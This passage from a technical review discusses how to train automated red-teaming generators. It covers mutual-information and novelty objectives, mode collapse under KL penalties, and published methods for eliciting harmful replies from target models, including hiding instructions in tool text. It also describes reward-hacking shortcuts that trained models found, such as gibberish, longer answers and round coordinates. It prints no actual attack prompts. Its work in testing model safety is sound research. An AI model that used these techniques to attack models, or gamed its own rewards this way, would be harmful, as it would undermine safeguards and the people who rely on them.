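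Exponentiating the first term gives the Conditional-Vendi score, which measures variety from the model, and exponentiating the second gives the Information-Vendi score, which measures variety from the prompts. The split is the same as in the test-generation objective, although it uses matrix entropies instead of Shannon entropies, and Information-Vendi corresponds to the quantity a tester wants to raise.

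Unlike ordinary mutual information, this version accounts for how similar the responses are. If two unrelated prompts each draw a fixed response, and those responses have a similarity of zero, Information-Vendi is 2. At a similarity of 0.9 it falls to 1.22, and at 0.99 to 1.03, so "Yes." and "Yes!" would count as nearly the same outcome. Random strings might still score highly, unless the similarity measure treated them as alike.

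Jalali and colleagues checked the split with an image generator and up to ten kinds of animal. When the prompts asked only for "an animal", both the ordinary Vendi score and the conditional score rose as the number of kinds increased. When the prompts named the animal, the ordinary score still rose, but the conditional score rose only slightly, because the variety now came from the prompts. They also had Llama 2 write 20,000 short stories at each of four settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next token. The conditional score rose from 45.4 at the lowest temperature to 49.6 at the highest. A measure that ignored the prompts could also rise like this if the prompts were more varied.

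The scores need many samples. In tests on image captions, the basic Conditional-Vendi score had not converged after 25,000 samples, while a simplified version that keeps only the largest eigenvalues converged before 15,000. Jalali and colleagues name as a limitation that the scores also depend on the embedding used to compute similarities. Their experiments show that the conditional score changes with the variety that comes from the model and changes little with the variety of the prompts. They did not test whether prompts with a high Information-Vendi score uncover more kinds of failure.

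## Problems in optimising the estimate, and remedies

Once a tester has decided which differences between responses count, the generator still has to be trained on the estimate, and long responses make that difficult. Suppose a batch has $K$ prompts, and each response is $\Delta$ nats likelier under its own prompt than under any other. The guesser in the contrastive bound then gives the true prompt a probability of

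$$g = \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)e^{-\Delta}}$$

The derivative of a response's term with respect to the log-likelihood of the true pair is $1-g$, which measures the strength of the training signal. It is close to 1 when the guesser can't tell the prompts apart and close to 0 when it is certain. With 64 prompts, the values are:

| Gap $\Delta$ (nats) | Bound (nats) | Training signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
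| 5 | 3.81 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 4.16 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 4.16 | 0.00000013 |

At a gap of 20 nats, the signal is about one ten-millionth of its maximum. Long responses can easily reach this gap, as explained earlier.

This gradient matters directly when the trained model also computes the scores, as in SAMI. A generator trained by reinforcement learning receives only a reward, but the reward flattens in the same way. The rewards for prompts with gaps of 20 and 40 nats differ by at most about a ten-millionth of a nat, which is too little for training to favour either prompt.

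Adding random prompts to the batch hardly helps. At a gap of 20 nats, it would take about 485 million of them to bring the signal back to one half. Dividing every log-likelihood by a constant, called a temperature, takes far less compute. With a temperature of 10, the gap becomes 2 nats and the signal rises to 0.90. The result is still a lower bound, because any critic gives a lower bound, but the bound falls from 4.2 nats to 1.9. The generator can then increase its reward by widening the gap further, and longer or more oddly formatted responses may be the easiest way to do so.

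### Hard negatives

Another remedy is to compare each response with hard negatives, which are wrong prompts that could plausibly have produced it. If one of the 63 wrong prompts has a gap of 3 nats instead of 20, the signal rises to about 0.05, roughly 365,000 times its previous value.

Helm and Gurevych (2026), in *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum*, tested hard negatives while training a model to answer questions about large images. The model picks a rectangle through a tool call, receives an enlarged view of it, and writes an answer. The reward is a contrastive term with two candidates, comparing the likelihood of that answer given the chosen rectangle with its likelihood given a different one. The variables are therefore the enlarged region and the model's answer. The model receives the reward only when its answer is correct.

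They controlled the difficulty through the overlap between the two rectangles, measured as a share of their combined area. The overlap was zero for the first 30% of training, then rose steadily to a maximum at the end. The table gives the average accuracy of Qwen 2.5 VL 7B on four image benchmarks.

| Final overlap | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% (easy negatives throughout) | 71.96% |
| 15% | 73.34% |
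| 17.5% | 75.40% |
| 20% | 65.53% |

The best curriculum beat easy negatives by 3.4 percentage points, but slightly harder negatives did much worse than easy ones. Helm and Gurevych describe overlaps from 15% to 20% as the good range, which is hard to reconcile with the last row. They report one result per setting, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

A flat bonus for using the tool and answering correctly, with no contrast, reached 74.83%. On two other models, InternVL 3.5 and Gemma 4, the contrastive reward did worse than the flat bonus, although it did slightly better on InternVL after further training on correct answers alone. The ablation is good evidence that difficulty matters within a contrastive reward, but weak evidence for using such a reward at all.

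Helm and Gurevych's average reward would have been a lower bound on conditional mutual information if they had drawn the second rectangle from the model's own choices. They chose not to because mutual information would reward the model for zooming in on many different places, and most of their images have only one place worth examining. This reason doesn't apply to a tester, who wants that variety.

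Choosing negatives by hand can also make the estimate much too high. In the earlier example with 99 prompts that always draw a refusal and one that always gets an answer, the mutual information is 0.056 nats. If the tester compared every prompt with one that had the opposite outcome, the estimate would be $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. A safer way to get harder negatives is to narrow the context, for instance from a broad topic to a single harmful request, and draw the comparison prompts at random within it. The estimate is then a valid lower bound on the information within the narrower context.

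### Gibberish and other shortcuts

A generator can also raise the estimate by writing nonsense, if different nonsense draws different responses. Fränken and colleagues kept SAMI's training short to guard against gibberish. They also tried a KL penalty, but it did not help in their initial tests.

Those tests are reported without figures, so they are little evidence against KL penalties in general. Stopping early leaves the incentive in place. It suits a method that needs only a dozen updates better than a generator that has to search for attacks over a long training run.

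Whether a penalty can prevent gibberish depends partly on its size. Suppose the reference model gives a fluent prompt a log-likelihood of −60 and a garbled one −200, and the generator writes both equally often. The penalty is then $140\beta$ larger for the garbled prompt. With $\beta = 0.001$, the difference is 0.14, which even a modest reward for distinctive responses could outweigh. With $\beta = 0.04$, it is 5.6, more than the maximum contrastive reward for a batch of 64 prompts.

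Shortcuts can also appear in readable text. When Helm and Gurevych trained a model only on easy negatives, it began to write longer answers and repeat words from its earlier reasoning, despite a KL penalty. One question asked for the colour of a man's backpack. The model trained with the curriculum enlarged 0.8% of the image and correctly answered blue. The model trained on easy negatives guessed black before zooming in, enlarged 21% of the image, and repeated its guess.

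Helm and Gurevych explain that the answer is both the model's behaviour and the measure of how good the zoom was. If an answer earns a high reward, training makes that answer more likely even when the zoom was poor. They suggest withholding the extra reward from the answer's tokens, but did not test this. In test generation, the target's weights never change, so training can't teach it to write answers that score well, but the generator can still write inputs that instruct it to answer at length or quote the prompt.

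InternVL and Gemma used a different shortcut, choosing rectangles with round coordinates, such as 100 and 400, which were easy to distinguish from the irregular coordinates of the automatically generated negatives. Helm and Gurevych fixed this by keeping the coordinates in the text the same and changing only the enlarged image. A tester who compared generated prompts with human-written ones could have the same problem, because the generator might be rewarded for a recognisable style. Drawing the negatives from the generator avoids this.

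### How a KL penalty can narrow the generator

A stronger KL penalty may reduce gibberish, but it also favours prompts that were already common. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues argue that collapse can be the correct solution to the training objective, whatever algorithm optimises it. From the form of the best generator, given earlier, they derive when two prompts end up equally likely:

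$$\bar R(x_2) - \bar R(x_1) = \beta\big[\ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_1) - \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_2)\big]$$

For two outputs to be equally likely, the rarer one's reward must be higher by $\beta$ times the difference in their reference log-probabilities. In one example, two outputs have rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and reference log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95, so they are equally likely at $\beta \approx 0.13$. A weaker penalty favours the output with the higher reward, and a stronger one favours the output that is more common under the reference model. Another pair would generally need a different $\beta$, and if the rewards are equal but the reference probabilities differ, no positive $\beta$ makes the outputs equally likely.

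Reversing the direction of the KL divergence changes the best distribution, but that distribution still doesn't favour a rare output over a common one with the same reward. Adding only a reward for entropy still lets small differences in reward become huge differences in probability.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to conclude the opposite, since it proves that KL and entropy terms prevent mode collapse. The two results are compatible because they use different definitions of mode collapse. The proof shows that every output with some probability under the reference model keeps some probability. But if one attack is 22,000 times as likely as another, a tester who samples 1,000 prompts has only about a 4% chance of seeing the rarer one.

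GX-Chen and colleagues' correction is called mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). The trainer sets a threshold for a good output and picks as an anchor $z$ the good output that the reference model considers most likely. Every other good output then receives the reward

$$\bar r(x) = R(z) + \beta\big[\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big]$$

The extra reward exactly cancels the anchor's advantage under the reference model. Suppose two attacks always succeed and have reference log-probabilities of −30 and −40. Ordinary training leaves the first $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as the second. With $\beta = 0.02$, MARA gives the second attack an extra reward of 0.2, which makes the two equally likely at the optimum.

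The first test of this used a three-billion-parameter model that was rewarded for writing either 1 or 2. With an ordinary penalty, the model collapsed to a single answer in all but one of the runs. That answer was usually 1, which it had been more likely to write before training. With MARA, the model learned in many runs to write both about equally often.

On creative questions, the better of two versions of MARA produced an average of 4.62 functionally different answers, compared with 3.96 for GRPO and 4.01 for the untrained model. Diversity measured by sentence embeddings, however, stayed below the untrained model's. In molecule design, MARA found somewhat more high-scoring molecules, but no more structurally distinct groups of them.

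The molecule results point to a limitation for testers, which is that MARA equalises probability across individual outputs rather than across behaviours. If one weakness has 1,000 successful wordings and another has ten, the ideal distribution gives the first weakness 99% of the probability. MARA also removes the penalty's protection against gibberish that succeeds. A successful garbled prompt with a reference log-probability of −200 would get an extra 3.4 in the example above and become as common as the fluent attacks. The threshold would therefore need to include a readability check.

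Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each output's reward by its current probability, so that training no longer reinforces an output more strongly just because it is common. The divisor has to stay fixed during each update. Otherwise, the average of reward divided by probability is the sum of all rewards, which training can't change. With this change, output probabilities tend to become proportional to the rewards, and the KL penalty only has to keep the generator close to the reference model. But if a tester treats every wording as a separate output, this method has the same problem with paraphrases as MARA.

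A mutual-information term can deal with both problems, at least in a simple case. GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis assumes a fixed reward for each output, whereas a mutual-information reward falls as a prompt becomes more common. If every prompt draws its own distinct response, $I(X;Y)$ equals $H(X)$. Adding it to the objective with weight $\alpha$ changes the best generator to

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\bar R(x)}{\alpha+\beta}\right)$$

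With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.02$, the ratio between the two attacks falls from 22,000 to about 1.5. If the attacks were paraphrases that drew the same responses, their mutual information would be zero and the ratio would stay at 22,000, so the generator would gain nothing from rewording a known attack. This calculation uses the exact mutual information, and a noisy estimate that has reached its ceiling would reduce the ratio less.

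### Text that no longer depends on the input

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found a kind of collapse that ordinary measures of diversity do not detect. They used reinforcement learning to train language models, mainly Qwen2.5-3B, on puzzles, games, mathematics and other tasks, many of which took several turns. Here $X$ is everything the model has seen so far, and $Z$ is the reasoning it writes next. They trained the model that writes $Z$ and used no test generator.

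During training, the reasoning became less specific to the problem, a failure called template collapse. Developers often monitor entropy to detect loss of diversity, but the usual measures track only $H(Z \mid X)$, the conditional entropy of the reasoning $Z$ given the problem $X$. This stays high if a model picks stock paragraphs at random regardless of the problem, even though the mutual information $I(X;Z)$ is then zero.

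To estimate $I(X;Z)$, Wang and colleagues compute the likelihood of each piece of reasoning under every prompt in the batch. One proxy is retrieval accuracy, the share of cases in which the prompt that produced the reasoning gives it the highest likelihood. With eight prompts, accuracy would be about 12.5% if the reasoning did not depend on the prompt.

A second proxy subtracts the pooled log-likelihood from the log-likelihood under the true prompt, divides by the number of tokens, and scales the result by a running standard deviation. Before this scaling, it is the contrastive term divided by length, so it can't exceed $(\ln K)/T$ for $K$ prompts and $T$ tokens. For eight prompts and 100 tokens, the limit is about 0.02 nats per token. Changes in length can therefore change this proxy even when the dependence on the prompt stays the same.

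Across runs with different KL penalties, entropy bonuses and filters, the best mutual-information proxy had a rank correlation of 0.39 with task success. The entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. In the training curves, mutual information fell before performance did, which makes it useful as an early warning.

A correlation of 0.39 still leaves many exceptions. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, one run had a retrieval accuracy of 91% but solved 16% of the puzzles. The most successful run in the same set of comparisons solved 45% with a retrieval accuracy of 36%.

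Wang and colleagues explain template collapse as a problem of signal and noise. Reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same prompt. If they all earn the same reward, the comparison gives no direction for improvement, while the KL and entropy terms continue to change the model in much the same way for every prompt. For a fixed prompt, they show that

$$\|g_{\text{task}}(x)\| \le C\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R \mid X = x)}$$

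where $g_{\text{task}}$ is the part of the gradient that comes from the reward and $C$ is a constant. When they sorted prompts by reward variance, this part grew with the variance, while the gradient from the KL and entropy terms stayed about the same.

Their remedy is to rank the prompts by reward variance before each update and keep only as many of the top ones as are needed to reach a chosen share of the total variance, often 90%. If eight prompts had variances of 6, 3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, only the first two would remain. In one comparison on Sokoban, the filter kept an average of 3.2 of the eight prompts and raised success from 12.9% to 23.6%. Across the algorithms and text models they tested, average success rose by 0.8 to 6.9 percentage points.

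They also sorted the prompts by variance, split them into quarters, and trained a separate model on each quarter. Training on the two highest-variance quarters gave success rates of 21.1% and 19.5%, compared with 10.7% and 11.0% for the other two. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because they controlled which prompts each model learned from.

Another experiment fits less well. Keeping every prompt but only its best and worst attempts raised success to 16.8%, even though the mutual-information proxy, which measures dependence on the input, fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

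The filter helps only when variance distinguishes useful prompts from useless ones. In one experiment on the game FrozenLake, the variances were all fairly similar and filtering lowered success by five points. When Wang and colleagues made the game's outcomes more random, the benefit disappeared at the highest levels of randomness, because much of the variance then came from luck.

A test generator could suffer template collapse, writing the same attacks for every context. The prompt-response objective would not detect this, because ten prompts with ten distinct responses score $\ln 10$ within each context even if the generator uses the same ten prompts in every context. A tester could check for it by using the generator's own likelihoods to score each prompt under every context, which estimates $I(C;X)$, the mutual information between context and prompt.

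A tester could also adapt the filter to skip contexts in which all the prompts earn the same reward, but the target's randomness can make equally good prompts earn different rewards. If every prompt succeeds half the time, rewards based on single responses have a variance of 0.25. Averaging ten responses per prompt reduces that to 0.025. Filtering could also discard contexts where the target has refused every attempt so far, even though a tester may particularly want to find an attack there.

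### New responses that earn too little

When a learned classifier provides the reward, a generator can lose reward by finding a new kind of response. With four codes, a familiar response that the classifier assigns to the right code with 90% confidence earns $\ln 0.9 + \ln 4 \approx 1.28$ nats. If the classifier gives each code 25% for an unfamiliar response, the reward is zero. Even if the new response is the most distinctive yet, the generator usually moves away from it before the classifier can learn to recognise it.

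Strouse and colleagues described this problem in 2021 for agents that learn skills without a task. They trained several classifiers and added a reward for disagreement between them. With $q_i$ for each classifier's prediction and $\bar q$ for their average, the extra reward is

$$H(\bar q) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H(q_i)$$

For example, two classifiers might estimate which of two codes produced a new response. If one gives the first code a probability of 90% and the other gives it 10%, their average is 50% and the extra reward is 0.37 nats. If both give it 50%, the extra reward is zero. Classifiers tend to disagree about unfamiliar responses and agree about genuinely ambiguous ones, so the extra reward encourages exploration but not randomness. It shrinks as the classifiers see more examples.

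Likelihoods from the target avoid this problem, because they are as accurate for a new response as for a familiar one. But the generator still has to write the prompt that elicits the new response, and rewarding a certain kind of attack can't affect a generator that never writes one. Helm and Gurevych note a similar limit in their method, which can work only if the model sometimes succeeds with the tool before training.

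### Computing cost and limited access

The contrastive bound needs $K^2$ scores, so the computation grows quickly with $K$. With 64 prompts and 300-token responses, the target generates 19,200 tokens but has to score about 1.2 million. Scoring a token is much faster than generating one, because the model can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel.

Helm and Gurevych's method scores each answer under one extra rectangle. Scoring took 33% longer than in training on another tool-use reward, but total training time rose only 4%, from 34.5 to 35.9 hours. If scoring time grew in proportion to the number of negatives, using 63 would add about 110 hours.

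The tester can avoid most of this computation by scoring each response under a random subset of the prompts. With seven negatives instead of 63, a batch of 64 needs 512 scores instead of 4,096. The result is still a lower bound, but the ceiling falls from 4.2 nats to 2.1. Extra computation is also needed when mutual information is used only to monitor training. Wang and colleagues describe their proxies as needing no extra inference pass, but with 128 pieces of reasoning and eight prompts, their formula requires 1,024 likelihoods, 896 of them for mismatched pairs.

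When an interface returns only text, the tester needs a substitute for the target's likelihoods. The simplest is to score the responses with another model whose weights are available. The contrastive bound holds for any critic, so the estimate remains a lower bound for the real target, but it will be loose if the two models behave differently. For example, if the target has a distinctive refusal, the other model might assign it the same low probability under every prompt.

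Another option is to show a language model the response and the $K$ prompts and ask which prompt produced it. If it picks correctly a fraction $a$ of the time, that accuracy gives a bound:

$$I(X;Y) \ge \ln K + a\ln a + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{K-1}$$

This is the Barber–Agakov bound for a guesser that gives probability $a$ to the chosen prompt and divides the rest equally among the others. With eight prompts and an accuracy of 60%, the bound is 0.63 nats. The tester needs enough responses to measure $a$ with confidence. *RAGEN-2* also cites several methods that reconstruct a prompt from a model's output. Any such method that assigns probabilities to its reconstructions could act as the guesser without a list of candidates.

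| Method | Work for $K$ prompts | Type of estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's likelihoods | $K^2$ scores | Lower bound | Needs access to scores for supplied text |
| Another model's likelihoods | $K^2$ scores | Looser lower bound | May miss behaviour peculiar to the target |
| Classifier that guesses the code | $K$ predictions, plus training | Lower bound | Gives too little reward to new responses |
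| Language model that picks the prompt | $K$ multiple-choice questions | Lower bound | Ignores how confident each choice is |
| Counts of labelled outcomes | $mK$ responses, for $m$ per prompt | Slightly too high without correction | Needs many queries to the target |

The cheapest substitute depends on whether computing or querying the target costs more. Counting outcomes over 50 responses to each prompt in a batch of 64 takes 3,200 queries. The other methods can use one response per prompt, or 64 queries per batch, and run the remaining computation on models the tester controls.

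## Comparison with other ways of obtaining varied test inputs

Any search for varied tests needs a rule for when two tests count as different. The mutual-information objective compares the target model's responses, while most published red-teaming methods mainly compare the prompts by their wording, sentence embeddings, topics or goals.

One pair of tests can look more varied than another by embedding distance but less varied by mutual information. Suppose two prompts differ by one word and have an embedding similarity of 0.95, but the target model refuses one 90% of the time and the other 10%. Their cosine distance (one minus the similarity) is only 0.05, while the mutual information between prompt and refusal is 0.37 nats. Two paraphrases with a similarity of 0.3 and equal refusal rates have a cosine distance of 0.7 and no mutual information.

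### Novelty rewards

The curiosity-driven method of Hong and colleagues adds an entropy bonus and novelty rewards to the usual objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y) - \lambda_E \ln \pi(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)\Big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The entropy bonus, weighted by $\lambda_E$, favours prompts to which the generator assigns low probability. The two novelty rewards $B_i$ compare each prompt with all the prompts the generator has already produced during training. One falls as the prompt shares more short word sequences with those earlier prompts, and the other falls as its embedding becomes more similar to theirs.

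On GPT-2 and two small instruction-following models, this generator elicited toxic replies at least as often as one trained on the same reward without the entropy bonus and novelty rewards, and its successful prompts were generally more varied. The novelty rewards made the wording more varied, but the entropy bonus alone did not.

*DiveR-CT* changes the method in two ways. The first addresses a weakness in comparing each prompt with the whole history. Suppose the generator has written 10,000 prompts, and some unusual prompt has an average similarity of 0.1 to them. Sending that prompt 16 times raises the average only to about 0.101, so the generator can repeat it almost for free. *DiveR-CT* compares each prompt with only its $k$ nearest neighbours in the history, normally 16:

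$$B(x) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x' \in N_k(x)} \cos\big(\phi(x), \phi(x')\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is the embedding. After 16 copies, the average similarity is 1 and the prompt has the lowest possible novelty.

The second change turns success into a constraint. Ordinary training rewards a response with a harmfulness score of 0.96 more than one with 0.83, although a tester would count both as failures. *DiveR-CT* maximises novelty while keeping the average score above a threshold. It raises the weight on harmfulness when the average falls below the threshold and lowers it when the average is above.

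The table compares methods at similar success rates, on a version of GPT-2 trained to follow instructions. Higher diversity scores mean more variety.

| Training | Success rate | Wording diversity | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success reward only | 88.5% | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Curiosity reward | 86.8% | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| *DiveR-CT* | 86.9% | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Curiosity reward, lower success weight | 69.2% | 0.80 | 0.36 |
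| *DiveR-CT*, lower threshold | 68.6% | 0.83 | 0.39 |

Most of the improvement comes from having a novelty reward at all. The later refinements add much less, especially to embedding distance.

The choice of diversity measure can easily determine the result of a comparison. In one ablation, *DiveR-CT* went back to comparing each prompt with the whole history, which trained that variant to raise the average embedding distance. The average rose from 0.39 to 0.41, but wording diversity fell from 0.83 to 0.79.

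### Topics

Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *RedTopic*, argue that diversity measures based on wording and sentence embeddings miss repeated topics. They tested this on sets of existing adversarial prompts, some with many topics in one template and others with one topic in many templates. They also measured diversity with embeddings from Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies unsafe prompts and responses. The table gives the range over three sets of each kind, with scores multiplied by 100.

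| Prompts | Wording | Sentence embedding | Llama Guard embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One template, many topics | 1.1–3.7 | 20.9–27.2 | 10.9–15.2 |
| Many templates, one topic | 2.7–8.6 | 25.7–49.7 | 2.6–5.3 |

By the first two measures, rewriting one topic usually scored as more diverse than covering many. Llama Guard's embeddings reversed the order, but embeddings from another safety classifier, DuoGuard, hardly separated the two, giving 11.2–14.7 for the first row and 9.9–16.6 for the second.

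RedTopic trains a generator with a nearest-neighbour reward like *DiveR-CT*'s, computed on Llama Guard's embedding of the prompt and response together. It combines this reward with a harmfulness score using their harmonic mean, $2ab/(a+b)$, which is high only if both scores are high. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, although their ordinary average is 0.5.

CALM, an earlier generator, wrote mostly about assassins when attacking GPT-4o. Its wording diversity was 20.9, close to RedTopic's 21.9, but its topic diversity was only 1.1, compared with 13.9 for RedTopic. RedTopic was trained directly on the topic measure, so its large lead there is unsurprising. A more independent measure is how evenly successful attacks are spread over standard hazard categories. The entropy of this distribution was 21% higher for RedTopic than for other generators that had no preset topics.

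### Sampling in proportion to reward

Another approach uses no measure of similarity between prompts. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, train the generator as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. Their reward is

$$R(x) = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\ln h(x,y)\big]\right)\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}$$

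where $h(x,y)$ is a classifier's probability that the response is harmful. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control how strongly the reward favours harmful responses and natural-sounding prompts. Training minimises

$$\left(\ln\frac{Z\,\pi(x)}{R(x)}\right)^{2}$$

with $Z$ a learned constant. The loss is zero for every prompt only when $\pi(x) = R(x)/Z$. A prompt with a tenth of another's reward then appears a tenth as often, instead of disappearing.

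With $\gamma = 1$, this ideal distribution has the same form as the optimum under a KL penalty, with $\ln h$ as the reward. In practice, the methods therefore differ mainly in training, which here also uses stored prompts and samples drawn at varied temperatures. Every wording still gets its own share of the probability, so a weakness with many wordings leaves little probability for one with few, as it does under GX-Chen and colleagues' MARA.

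The reference model's factor can also strongly favour short prompts. Lee and colleagues give three grammatical prompts that drew harmful replies with nearly equal scores. The logarithm of this factor was −26 for the shortest prompt and −83 and −88 for the others, so the factor alone makes the shortest about $e^{57}$ times as likely as the next most likely.

To correct this, Lee and colleagues save the prompts that pass thresholds for harmfulness and fluency, then train a fresh copy of the original model on them, weighting each equally. Against Gemma 2B, the success rate rose from 11.6% after the first stage to 85.2% after the second. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 98.5%, but its prompts were almost identical and never worked on nine of ten other models. The two-stage generator's prompts worked on those ten models between 23% and 77% of the time. This is indirect evidence of useful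 variety, because near-identical prompts all succeed or all fail on a new model.

### Assigned goals

A tester can also get variety by telling the generator what to aim for. In the OpenAI paper *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) have a language model write many goals, each with a yes-or-no criterion. One harmless goal is to make the target urge the user to exercise daily, and another model judges whether the response does so.

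They found that generators still reused a few tactics across goals. In the multi-step version, the generator therefore makes several attempts at each goal and earns more for attempts unlike its earlier ones. The full reward is a product, so a low score on any factor pulls down the total:

$$R = R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{example}} \times R_{\text{div}} \times R_{\text{length}}$$

The second factor keeps the first attempt close to an example written for the goal. The third applies from the second attempt onwards:

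$$R_{\text{div}} = 1 - \max_{t<T}\, \cos\big(\phi_s(x_t), \phi_s(x_T)\big)$$

Here $\phi_s$ is the prompt's embedding with the directions that describe the batch's goals removed, so what remains should describe style. The last factor penalises long prompts, because the generator could otherwise raise its diversity by adding arbitrary text.

Beutel and colleagues tested these methods on GPT-4 Turbo, with a general moderation classifier judging success:

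| Generator | Success rate | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one example in its prompt | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Success reward only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity reward | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Assigned goals, single step | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Assigned goals, multi-step | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Assigned goals, multi-step, style only | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The goal-based generators beat the curiosity reward on both counts, but they rarely achieved their goals. The single-step generator met the criterion for its goal 15% of the time, and the multi-step ones 3%. Half the success reward came from the moderation classifier, and the generators mostly learned to satisfy that, so they produced fewer kinds of failure than there were goals. The second task was to hide instructions in text that the target reads from a tool. There, the criterion was the only success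 reward, and the trained generators met their goals 32% to 42% of the time.

An assigned goal resembles a latent code with a meaning fixed in advance. In both cases, another model checks the response for the effect of the goal or code. But Beutel and colleagues' judge scores a response against one goal at a time, so a response that satisfied every goal would get the highest score whichever goal was assigned. A classifier predicting which goal the generator had received would do no better than chance on such a response.

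More recent work relies heavily on goals. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) starts from a plain-language description of a goal. A large model turns this description into specific examples, ways to disguise the request and a rubric for judging success. Combining these gave 36,220 instructions for training Qwen3-8B as the generator.

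Padmakumar and colleagues use a reward with three levels: lowest for badly formatted output, slightly higher for a failed attack and highest for a successful one. The reward has no diversity term, so the variety has to come from the instructions. Training made the generator more effective than the original Qwen3-8B, including on goals it had not seen. For those goals, the researchers measured success with detectors they had kept out of training, taken from the open-source vulnerability scanner garak.

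### A grid of behaviours

Quality-diversity search divides the possible results into cells and tries to find a good example for each. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (QDRT), Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) combine 14 categories of harm with 11 styles of prompt, such as slang or role play, to make 154 cells.

The generator receives a category $c$ and a style $s$, and its reward is

$$r(c,s,x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[p(c \mid x,y)\; p(s \mid x)\; h(x,y)\big]$$

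The reward is the product of three numbers. The first two are judges' probabilities that the attack belongs in the requested cell, and the third is the harmfulness score. If they are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the reward is 0.36. Each cell has its own store of past prompts for further training. When a store is full, a new prompt can replace only the least harmful prompt in that store, so common kinds of attack cannot displace rare ones. Four generators share the styles, and each is regularly assigned the styles it has been producing most.

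Wang and colleagues gave each reinforcement-learning method the same number of evaluations and measured the share of cells with at least one prompt. The supervised generator in the table learned only from examples labelled with their cell.

| Target | Success reward only | GFlowNet | Supervised, told the cell | QDRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 74% | 75% | 96% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58% | 75% | 83% | 98% |
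| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68% | 80% | 82% | 98% |

Even without reinforcement learning, a generator that was told which cell to fill matched or beat the GFlowNet, so part of QDRT's advantage comes from training on the categories used to score it. Coverage also counts cells whose best prompt has a low harmfulness score. Dividing the total score by the number of filled cells gives a rough correction. On Llama 3.1, this average was about 0.69 for QDRT and 0.70 for the GFlowNet, so QDRT filled more cells with about the same average score.

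To check whether the result depended on the judge of style, Wang and colleagues relabelled every prompt's style with a Qwen model not used in training. QDRT still led, although its total score on Llama 3.1 fell from 102.2 to 96.2 and the GFlowNet's fell from 80.2 to 71.7. The harmfulness scores still came from Llama Guard 3, which had also provided the training reward.

The category factor resembles the classifier reward for a latent code, except that the judge is given the prompt as well as the response. The style factor depends only on the prompt. If the generator writes one request in 11 styles and the target gives the same harmful reply each time, the prompts fill 11 cells, but the mutual information is zero. All 11 prompts are useful to a tester who wants to know which styles work, but they show only one thing the target does wrong.

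### Comparing the responses

Choosing tests by their outputs is an old idea in software testing. A tester with thousands of possible inputs and time to check only some of the results can favour inputs whose outputs differ from those already seen. If the program is deterministic, a new output must be due to the change in input. A language model can give different outputs to the same input, so the tester also has to account for the model's randomness. Mutual information does this by subtracting $H(Y \mid X, C)$.

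Hong and colleagues tested a baseline that they describe as rewarding distance between the target's responses. It was about as successful as their curiosity method, but its prompts were less varied in wording and embedding. They conclude that diverse responses do not lead to diverse test cases. However, they had trained the curiosity method on close versions of these two measures of prompt variety, and they did not compare how varied the responses were. They also attribute the baseline to Casper and colleagues, whose diversity term compared the prompts in a batch rather than the responses. The result is therefore weak evidence about response-based rewards and no evidence about mutual information in particular.

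Hong and colleagues' explanation does point to a real problem: the baseline doesn't account for earlier prompts. Neither does the information objective. A generator with ten distinguishable prompts scores 2.3 nats on its first thousand queries and again on its next thousand, although the second thousand may add little. A novelty reward would be lower for the second thousand.

One possible remedy is to include earlier prompts among the negatives, so that a response already typical of an old prompt earns a lower reward. With 100 prompts in the comparison, a completely distinctive response earns $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats. If one old prompt is equally likely to produce it, the reward falls only slightly, to $\ln 50 \approx 3.9$. With 16 such prompts, it falls to $\ln(100/17) \approx 1.8$. Including old prompts would also mean that the average reward no longer estimates the mutual information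 for the current generator.

The table shows how the methods treat two kinds of new prompt.

| Method | What counts as different | New wording, same response | Similar wording, new response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty rewards | Prompt's wording and embedding | Rewarded | Little novelty reward |
| RedTopic | Mainly topic of prompt and response | Little topic reward if the topic is the same | Depends on the embedding |
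| GFlowNet | Every prompt is separate | Own share of samples | Own share of samples |
| Assigned goals, multi-step | Goal, then prompt style | Rewarded if the style is new | Little diversity reward |
| QDRT | Category of harm and prompt style | Fills a cell if the style is new | Fills a cell if the category is new |
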